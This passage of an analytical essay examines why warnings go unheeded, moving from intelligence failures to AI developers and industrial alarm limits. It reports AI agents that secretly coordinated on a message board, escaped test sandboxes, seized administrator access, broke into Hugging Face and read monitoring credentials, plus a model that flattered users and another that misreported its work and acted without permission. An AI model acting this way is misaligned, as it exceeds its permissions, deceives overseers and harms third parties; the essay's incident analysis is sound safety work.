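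Such repairs make a better decision more likely but don't guarantee one. Many Israeli officers knew about "Jericho Wall" and still thought it unrealistic, so Halevi might have thought so too. Making leaders more willing to listen also seems harder than repairing a distribution list. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a report in which the October Council said that Israeli personnel still feared raising warnings nearly three years after the attack. The council represents victims' families and has campaigned for an official inquiry, so its report is not neutral evidence.

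### The warnings nobody counts

An inquiry starts with a disaster and works back to the warnings before it. Suppose analysts send 50 warnings of an attack every year for 20 years, and one attack occurs, just after the last 5 of the 1,000 warnings. The investigators study those five, which all look correct. The leader who received them knew only that hundreds of similar warnings had not been followed by an attack. To judge whether he should have acted, the investigators would need to know how those earlier warnings compared with the last five.

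Inquiries are a poor test of crowding out because they seldom have a count of the other warnings that seemed equally serious but were false. The number of bin Laden articles, for example, shows only how many warnings Bush received on one subject. Even the link between the warnings and the attack may be uncertain. The 9/11 Commission could not say for certain whether the dramatic reports of summer 2001 were related to the September 11 plot.

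Some apparent false alarms may be correct warnings of attacks that the enemy then postponed. In mid-July 2001, reports suggested that bin Laden had delayed his plans by perhaps two months but had not abandoned them. Israeli investigators concluded that Hamas had come close to carrying out its "Jericho Wall" plan at least twice in the two years before it attacked. If Israel had raised an alert on one of those occasions and Hamas had held back, officers would probably have logged a false alarm and trusted the next warning less.

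Studying only disasters also makes it hard to identify causes. Investigators of the 1973 and 2023 attacks found fixed beliefs and junior staff who were ignored, but most large organizations probably also have both in quiet years. To show that these faults cause surprises, researchers would have to compare disasters with occasions when leaders dismissed a similar warning and nothing happened, or acted on one and prevented an attack. Prevented attacks are especially hard to study because nobody can be sure they would have occurred.

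Knowing the outcome distorts judgment too. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged the stated ending more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. A reader of the August 6 article today is bound to notice the word "hijackings." Readers in 2001 saw it alongside a reported threat to use explosives and an older report of a hijacking plot to free prisoners.

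An inquiry's scope also limits its findings. The Israeli army's first investigations did not examine its handling of "Jericho Wall." Fabian, in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*, reports that the army appointed a panel to do so in November 2025 and gave it two months. In July 2026, the panel's head, Roni Numa, still described the investigation as under way, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Ynet reports that information about the plan first reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in 2018, but the panel's mandate covers only the military, so it cannot establish whether political leaders overruled a warning.

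In November 2026, Israeli lawmakers voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill for an independent inquiry into the October 7 attack, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The inquiry would have to publish interim findings within a year. Until then, any account of who knew what in 2023 is provisional.

A safety team can avoid some of these problems by keeping the warnings that no incident followed. After an incident, it could mix the warnings that preceded it with others from quiet months and ask outside reviewers which ones justified action. The reviewers should not know which warnings came before the incident. If they cannot pick those out, the executive probably had no good reason to treat them differently either.

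## The warnings before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in started from the damage and worked back to the warnings, as the official inquiries into surprise attacks did. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI dated those warnings, some to the minute, and described how staff responded to most of them.

The record starts with training runs in May, when AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. The notes grew into a message board. On May 26, agents also used the service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. By late June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, were using the message board too.

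| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | On-call responders, after an alert from a security monitoring tool | Agents in ExploitGym scanning the research network and using the message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
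| July 5 | Incident responders, after an outage and another alert | Signs of an administrator-level break-in to the software service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | Responders, after an alert from the monitoring tool | Unusual use of internal credentials, later traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |

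Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that linked its agents to the break-in, and it made the link public on July 21.

### What each group knew

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different faults. Staff noticed signs in May, June and early July, before the break-in, but no single group seems to have seen the whole problem.

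The team in May knew that agents were exchanging messages and getting online. The responders in June knew about the message board and the scanning, but apparently not that agents had given themselves administrator access to the software service the day before. The leaders of the response in July knew about the administrator access, but did not know that the message board existed or that it was important.

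Without that piece, the leaders could easily take the problem for an ordinary security flaw, and the repairs were suited to that kind of flaw. Staff blocked the route the agents had used, removed shared credentials and told the service's developer about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, but only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the company's report.

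Someone who knew about the message board might have asked what the agents had learned from using it. Some of the models had trained while it existed, and new software could not undo that training. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service started, and they had a new message board later that day.

OpenAI does not say in its report whom the team in May told, if anyone. The team may have kept the warning to itself, or a manager may not have passed it on. Or the team may not have seen it as a warning, since notes between agents had not yet done visible harm.

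### How staff judged severity

The June 27 alert was correct, and responders found its cause, but the on-call staff judged that the test could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have seen an innocent explanation for a network scan, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, much as Egypt's troop movements in 1973 looked like an exercise. But ExploitGym was meant to measure whether agents could break into the targets it gave them, and neither the research network nor the message board was one of those targets.

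OpenAI's new 30-minute rule might not have changed this decision. Staff had established on June 27 that the alert was true, which would be a reason to pause under the rule. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as one about a model crossing a critical security boundary, so it would not have applied if someone had classed the scan as less serious.

Staff seem to have responded in proportion to the damage they could see. Notes between agents had done no damage, and OpenAI describes no response to them. The network scan led to an investigation, and the outage led to a shutdown. Visible damage is a poor guide to severity when the main danger is what the agents might do next. It would be safer to judge severity by whether agents had done something the test environment was supposed to prevent, and by that standard the sighting in May was already serious. OpenAI now plans to use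 this standard in its escalation triggers.

### Who could stop the tests

The on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which suggests that someone else had the final say. OpenAI does not name that person or whoever approved the restart on July 7. The restart may have been the better opportunity to prevent the break-in. On June 27, somebody would have had to act on uncertain evidence to interrupt a running test. After the outage, the company could have kept the hacking tests off until someone explained what the agents had been doing.

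A pause on June 27 would probably have helped only if someone had used the time to find the administrator accounts, or to connect the message board with what the team had seen in May. The rebuild interrupted the agents' activity, but they found another way out soon after the tests resumed.

Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 was another warning. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had been using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials since May. If the person who contacted Hugging Face had known that, OpenAI might have suspected its own models two or three days earlier.

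The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. If staff had been paged immediately and had paused the tests within 30 minutes, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents started reading those secrets.

The alert was about internal credentials, and responders connected it to ExploitGym only later, so they may not have known at first which tests to stop. A rule to pause when in doubt works only if staff know what to pause and are able to pause it. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by type. It needed them in July, when staff reported that they had shut down every model in the family by July 23, but then found another version and shut it down on July 29.

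### Whether too many alerts were to blame

A responder with a long queue might have accepted the first plausible explanation for the June 27 alert. OpenAI does not say in its report how many alerts staff handled between May and July, how many were false, or how many people were on call, so readers cannot tell whether staff were overloaded.

The details OpenAI gives don't fit well with the idea that other alerts crowded out the warnings. Staff traced the June alert to a particular test and found the message board. They took the software service offline on the same day as the July 5 warning. A long queue of alerts could still have made the June investigation less thorough, which might explain why nobody found the administrator accounts until eight days later. It could also have discouraged the on-call staff from writing up a case they considered closed.

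Staff may also have become used to this sort of behavior. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." US representative Greg Casar (2026) asked the company how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote to its reply but gave no count.

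Outsiders could better judge the June decision if they knew how many similar cases had come before it. If the on-call staff had seen four, all harmless, the rule of succession would put the chance that the next one was serious at 17 percent, the same as the chance that the engineer's fifth alert was real. If they had seen 50, all harmless, the chance would be about 2 percent.

Even at a 2 percent probability, stopping the test would have been worthwhile if the loss it could avert was more than about 50 times the loss from stopping. A pause of a few days would have delayed one set of tests. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff on June 27 could not have known this would happen, but they knew that agents in a closed environment were coordinating and exploring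 the company's network.

### The emails that executives answered

Two employees had emailed top executives a more general warning months before the models "went rogue," according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

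*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a fuller Chinese account of the story, includes OpenAI's response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening safeguards on research and testing, but needed to improve faster. In this account, he neither confirms nor disputes the email exchange.

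The *Times* saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous, and neither account gives the exact dates or names the executives who replied. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make most day-to-day security decisions, but that does not establish that either of them answered the emails.

Executives answered the employees, despite the headline's claim that OpenAI ignored them, so the emails are closer to a warning that was overruled than to one that got lost. But the executives reportedly explained only why the company was in a hurry and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. Their answer is therefore weak evidence that they had understood the concern.

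The employees seem to have identified a real weakness. Before the break-in, OpenAI used software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at recognizing this kind of behavior.

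Even if the estimate is right and better monitoring would have paged staff a day before the break-in, they already had much earlier warnings. A team saw the agents online in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. The page would have helped only if the people who received it had taken it more seriously than those earlier signs.

The executives also had reason to hesitate, because adding monitoring before a release could have delayed it. As the *Times* describes them, the emails were about a general weakness, not a particular incident. A busy executive might reasonably have asked for an example before delaying a release.

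By late May the internal team had seen agents get online from a closed test. If the emails came before then, this was new evidence for a concern that the executives had already rejected. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* describes anyone telling the executives about it. An executive who rejects a warning could say in advance what evidence would change her mind, such as an agent getting online from a closed test, and ask to be told at once if it appears. The team would then have had a clear reason to contact her in May, even if the agents had done no damage.

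Sending executives fewer warnings would not have solved either problem, because the alerts seem to have stopped at lower levels of the company and executives had already answered the emails. OpenAI's board could have overruled the release schedule, but neither account of the emails mentions the board. Blumenthal asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

The emails may not have been the only warnings. Two employees told the *Times* that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company either ignored them or acted very slowly. Reporters went looking for such warnings because a break-in had followed. The executives may also have received many requests for delays that turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody has published a count.

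In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw to OpenAI that could expose people's ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. He said the report sat unanswered in the company's official program until he contacted Stuckey and employees he knew. It then reached the right engineers, who began working on the flaw. Pusateri said the company acts promptly on reports from outside researchers.

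### How much OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have." "Could have" means only that staff had an opportunity, while "should have" accepts that they made a mistake. OpenAI also acknowledges in the summary that weaknesses in escalating early signs contributed to the incident.

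OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident but limited the period they could examine. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives that period as July 7 to 13, while Casar gives it as June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude the sighting in May. The two groups also focused on how the agents behaved. The public account of what staff knew, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

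Casar called OpenAI's answers to his questions "insufficient" and objected that the company had not released the agents' logs. He also wrote that OpenAI let evaluations continue after the alerts on both June 27 and July 5. This is accurate for June 27 but omits that staff took the compromised service offline on July 5 and restarted the hacking tests two days later.

Blumenthal raised the possibility of another missed warning. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the posts by June and cut off the agents' access. If they are right, someone at the company had seen agents coordinating on a public website before the leaders dealt with the outage on July 5. OpenAI's report does not mention the website, and the researchers have not established who at the company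 knew about it.

In OpenAI's defense, it disclosed both the May sighting and the June 27 decision, though they were embarrassing. It also called the report technical and said it was separately reviewing how staff respond to such incidents. That review could explain the on-call staff's reasons. But the firing of two safety researchers who worked on the investigation may make employees reluctant to discuss those reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired them over what it calls violations of its information policies.

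Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked AI agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would help outsiders check OpenAI's account of the agents, but investigators would need staff messages and incident logs to learn why staff let the test continue on June 27. Investigators may eventually get those documents, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

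## Other documented escalations at AI developers

OpenAI's executives answered the emails about monitoring by citing the release schedule. In April 2025, the company had already had to choose between acting on a vague worry and launching an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, as planned.

### A feeling that something was off

Before OpenAI releases an update, its experts talk to the new version in what staff informally call "vibe checks." According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of these testers were concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users.

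The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users react to two versions of a product, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. The company had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

OpenAI finished the rollout, which it later described as "the wrong call," on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was flattering people, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

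The testers' warning reached the decision-makers, who overruled it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of the automated tests and the A/B test outweigh the vibe checks. But the testers had reported a feeling about the model's tone and had not predicted that the model would encourage someone in distress. In SBAR terms, they gave the situation without an assessment or a recommendation.

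The testers may not have been able to say more. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI research, points out that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with a strange model, and that relying on such judgments feels risky. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. That many scores can easily outweigh the unease of a few testers.

But the scores were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same ratings. A model that had learned to please users would probably score well in these tests whether or not it was good for them. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

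Suppose 5 percent of updates have a serious flattery problem, and testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Their unease raises the chance of a problem from 5 to 24 percent. If good updates pass the A/B test 90 percent of the time and flattering ones pass 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 22 percent. If flattering updates passed 20 percent of the time, a pass would lower it to about 7 percent. Before letting a good score outweigh the testers' unease, the executive should therefore ask how likely the same score would be if the testers were right.

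To factor the testers' unease into this calculation, a company needs a record of how often such unease has been justified. It could build one by having each tester write down, before seeing any scores, the chance that the update should be held back. That would be slow, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The company could test the concerns more quickly by having testers pick out the conversations that bothered them and having other people compare the old and new versions' replies to similar messages without knowing which was which. At a 22 percent chance of a problem, a short delay for this test is worthwhile if the harm it could avert is more than about five times the harm caused by waiting.

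OpenAI promised that behavior problems such as deception and hallucination could block future launches, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. But it did not disclose how many testers had been uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't judge whether the testers' unease deserved more weight at the time or only seems to in hindsight.

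### The decision not to call the police

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in about a day, but its staff faced a less reversible decision in June 2025, when an automated system flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. After reviewing them, the company banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, killed eight people, six of them at a school, according to the authorities.

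O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Reviewers found that the user had broken the company's rules, but they found no "credible and imminent planning," the threshold for referring a case to law enforcement.

O'Leary argues for a high threshold because the company must also protect the privacy of the vast majority of its users, who use ChatGPT responsibly. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small error rate would send many innocent people's conversations to the police.

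Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent conversations, and 5 of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict threshold that catches 2 of the 5 and wrongly refers 0.2 percent of the others gives the police about 22 names. A looser one that catches 4 and wrongly refers 5 percent gives them about 504. Each additional attacker caught means about 240 more needless referrals. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting, but only if the police had time to look into 504 names and could do something useful when they found the right ones. OpenAI also cannot see how many reports the police get from other companies and the public.

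Requiring a threat to be imminent causes a separate problem. The system flagged the user eight months before the shooting, when a reviewer looking for an attack in the next few days might correctly have found no sign of one. A strict imminence requirement excludes the early warnings that leave the most time to act, much as waiting for conclusive evidence of an invasion can leave an army too little time to mobilize.

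OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. According to O'Leary, the company now recognizes that a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and it consults mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which software flags an account and trained staff read the conversation in context. The staff pass a limited number of cases to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. The company still notifies the police only about an "imminent and credible" risk, but reviewers now accept more kinds of evidence of one.

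O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today, though O'Leary made that judgment knowing about the shooting. OpenAI had started refining its criteria several months before the letter, and so probably before the attack, but O'Leary does not mention anyone rechecking accounts the company had banned under the old criteria. When a safety team lowers its threshold, it should apply the new one to concerns it has already dismissed, starting with those that came closest to the old threshold.

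The ban may also have made the case seem closed. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. The company had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but it missed this one. When staff decide that a case falls just short of a referral, they could mark it so that any sign of the same person automatically brings it back to them.

### Three accounts of who decided

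*Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that victims and their families give a different account in their lawsuits, and that OpenAI disputes it.

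| Source | Who assessed the user | What they concluded | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statements | Human reviewers | The case did not meet the threshold for a referral | Not Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer |
| Press reports | About a dozen employees | After a debate, that the company should not alert the authorities | The same employees |
| Allegations in lawsuits | The Intelligence and Investigations team | The user was a credible threat, and the company should tell Canada's federal police | Lehane or someone under him, with approval from Sam Altman, the chief executive |

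The accounts imply different remedies. If the employees who reviewed the case decided it themselves, the concern never reached the executives, and better criteria might have changed the result. If the lawsuits are right, specialists applied the criteria and found a credible threat, but people responsible for the company's reputation overruled them. In that case, looser criteria would not have been enough, and the specialists would have needed the authority to call the police themselves.

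The evidence for the second version is still thin. One complaint makes its claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief," a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but do not know firsthand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. The statements Bond quotes do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

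Internal messages from June 2025 could probably settle this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, but the company is contesting the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

It is also hard to tell how the new criteria have changed the number of referrals. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, about 700 a day, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. It doesn't list how many users the company referred to the police over possible violence. Without that number and some police record of how the cases turned out, outsiders can't tell whether the change has caught more dangerous people or mainly produced more false alarms.

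### Objections inside Meta

Court documents also describe an escalation at Meta. New Mexico's attorney general sued the company over harm to children on its platforms and obtained internal messages, some of which became public in January 2026. Reuters reported at the time that Meta's child safety staff had objected in early 2024 to companion chatbots, which could engage in romantic and sexual conversations. The state alleges that Meta, led by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, rejected staff recommendations for tighter limits to protect minors.

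None of the messages in the filing came from Zuckerberg. In one, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the product's managers had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's. Meta said the state had picked out documents that gave a misleading picture.

If the managers were reporting accurately, Zuckerberg overruled the child safety staff. If they were exaggerating, or had given him a weak version of the objection, the warning never properly reached him. The staff could not have told the difference, because in both cases they heard "no" from the same managers. Written reasons from Zuckerberg would have helped settle the question and given the court better evidence than an employee's account of what a manager said.

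### A release that OpenAI canceled

In September 2026, concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised during internal testing led the company to cancel the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

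OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. People expected a major improvement, especially in tasks without human help, and the company could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to models from Anthropic, a rival developer (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

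Unlike the GPT-4o testers, the researchers had tests of the behavior that worried them, and the results were worse than the previous model's. An executive could see what was wrong without trusting anyone's intuition. OpenAI had also changed its rules. In 2025 it used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, and after the GPT-4o episode it committed to letting such problems block a launch.

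The timing may have mattered as much as the evidence. The tests came after a summer of reports about AI agents breaking rules, including the Hugging Face break-in, and another incident would have been especially embarrassing. Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt but doubted that this was the whole explanation, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to news about safety problems. One case is not enough to tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release a year earlier.

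Acting on the warning also turned out to be a fairly small setback for OpenAI. The company intended to use the underlying model for later versions. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next release, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Executives may find a warning easier to accept if the recommendation is to fix a model and try again rather than give it up.

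Comparing a model with the last one makes a warning easy to understand, but it is a weak standard if the last model was also unsafe. On the day OpenAI canceled the release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation. A company that compares each model only with the one before could accept a small decline in safety every time, so the safety team should also compare each model with a fixed standard.

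Jackson's main objection was that OpenAI made the decision at all. A competitor with the same test results might have released its model, and governments had no say. That objection applies even if OpenAI's decision was correct.

### When raising a concern puts a job at risk

Employees who consider raising a concern also have to weigh how it might affect their careers. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported two conflicting explanations for the firings in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

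OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, one of the two outside groups that studied the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request. Korbak answered that talking to METR was part of the job.

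The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers might have broken a rule that the company rarely enforced, or one that was unclear about what they could tell an outside evaluator. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages to METR, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information.

The three fired safety researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the company's explanation is entirely accurate, because most of their former colleagues probably cannot see the evidence and have to guess which behavior led to the firings.

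Suppose an engineer thinks that if she reports a concern, she has a 2 percent chance of losing a job worth $500,000 to her. Reporting then costs her an expected $10,000, as much as the executive's half hour was worth on a quiet night. If the report prevents an accident, nearly all the benefit goes to other people. She may therefore keep quiet even when the company would gain a great deal from hearing her.

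A fee for sending messages can improve what the executive reads by discouraging senders who have little to tell her, but fear of dismissal discourages warnings that managers won't like, however strong the evidence is. The executive can't see the warnings that people decided not to send, so if she gets fewer after a firing, she may conclude that the problems have been solved.

### Why the public record is one-sided

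Most of these cases come from OpenAI, but that doesn't show that it handles warnings worse than other developers. It has so many users that it would have more public failures than a smaller company even at the same error rate. Bond reports that more than 30 lawsuits over harm involving chatbots had reached US courts before the September complaints about Tumbler Ridge, most of them about ChatGPT. Lawsuits also make failures more visible, because they produce documents and reporters look for more.

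OpenAI has also published detailed accounts of some of its own mistakes. Outsiders might never have known that testers had felt uneasy if OpenAI had not described the GPT-4o launch, so a developer that made the same launch decision and published nothing would look more careful.

But OpenAI may really have had more problems. Jackson criticizes it for repeatedly failing to secure its models internally, and for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The number of public cases can't show whether OpenAI has a worse record or is just larger or more open.

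The record is also skewed within each company, because warnings that people heed seldom become public. If an engineer reports a flaw and a colleague promptly fixes it, nobody gets hurt, sues or asks for the emails, and the company has little reason to announce that it nearly released something dangerous. GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception partly because it was so close to release that the company would have had to explain its absence. Zeff called the cancellation a "rare case" among major developers, but it is known to be rare only among releases that outsiders were expecting, since a company that drops a model six months earlier may not have to explain anything.

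The distortion can be large. Suppose a developer's staff escalate 200 serious concerns in a year, and executives act on 180 of them. Of the 20 they reject, 4 lead to harm that becomes public. Of the 180 they accept, only 1 becomes public, as a canceled release. Someone who counted the public cases would find that executives had rejected 4 warnings out of 5, when they had rejected 1 in 10. They would also miss the other 16 rejected warnings, including some that executives were probably right to dismiss as false alarms.

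Outsiders usually have to rely on the company to correct this picture. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. Lawyers and regulators can force companies to release some records, but they generally ask for documents about a particular disaster, so the records they obtain mostly add to the evidence on failures.

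Researchers could use a full internal log to count the warnings that executives accepted, but they could not always tell whether the executives were right to accept them. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so nobody can know whether it would have done serious harm. A hospital can test an alert by hiding it from half of its doctors, but an AI developer cannot responsibly release a model that failed its safety tests just to find out whether the tests were right.

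## Rules that limit or structure warnings

Before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI agreed that behavior problems could block a launch. Other organizations have also written rules in advance for handling warnings.

These rules differ in whether they cap the number of warnings a reader gets, sort warnings into severity tiers, name the person who must decide, set a deadline, or specify a default action. A cap can only help with the problem of warnings crowding each other out. Naming a decision-maker and setting a deadline make it harder for a warning to stall before it reaches the top of the company, and a default action applies if the decision-maker doesn't respond. None of these features stops a reader from overruling a correct warning, but a default action means she has to do so openly rather than by letting time pass.

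### Alarm limits in control rooms

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires damaged Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two control room operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators less effective. Their screens also gave no overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. Staff kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down.

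This is better evidence of crowding out than the intelligence failures, because investigators could count the competing alarms. But a shorter list of alarms would not have corrected the false valve reading, and a rule to shut the unit down if nobody could explain the problem within a set time might have helped as much.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published numerical limits in 1999 in EEMUA 191, a guide to industrial alarm systems now in its fourth edition, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The ISA-18.2 standard has similar limits. The International Society of Automation issued it in 2009 and updated it in 2016, according to ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022).

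IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the main targets for alarm systems. An operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes under normal conditions, and no more than ten in any ten minutes during an upset. A higher rate is a "flood," and the system should be in flood less than 1 percent of the time. About 80 percent of alarms should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. A signal should count as an alarm only if the operator has to act on it.

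These limits apply to everything one reader receives, so plant staff still have to decide which alarms to keep. Economists, by contrast, have proposed quotas for each sender.

### Where the numbers came from

The rate limit for normal conditions assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. Researchers found support for the limit during an upset only after EEMUA had published it. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study that used video recordings of operators in simulated emergencies to estimate that responding to an alarm took 49 seconds on average. Earlier research suggested that people should not be busy more than 80 percent of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

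Researchers at Louisiana State University tested higher alarm rates on a pipeline simulator. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) found that the performance of 39 volunteers fell sharply between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 professional operators in hour-long sessions at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Their response times differed significantly only between 25 and 30.

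Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that professional operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms take 13 minutes to handle, so a queue builds up if that many arrive every ten minutes. The operators protected the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the others.

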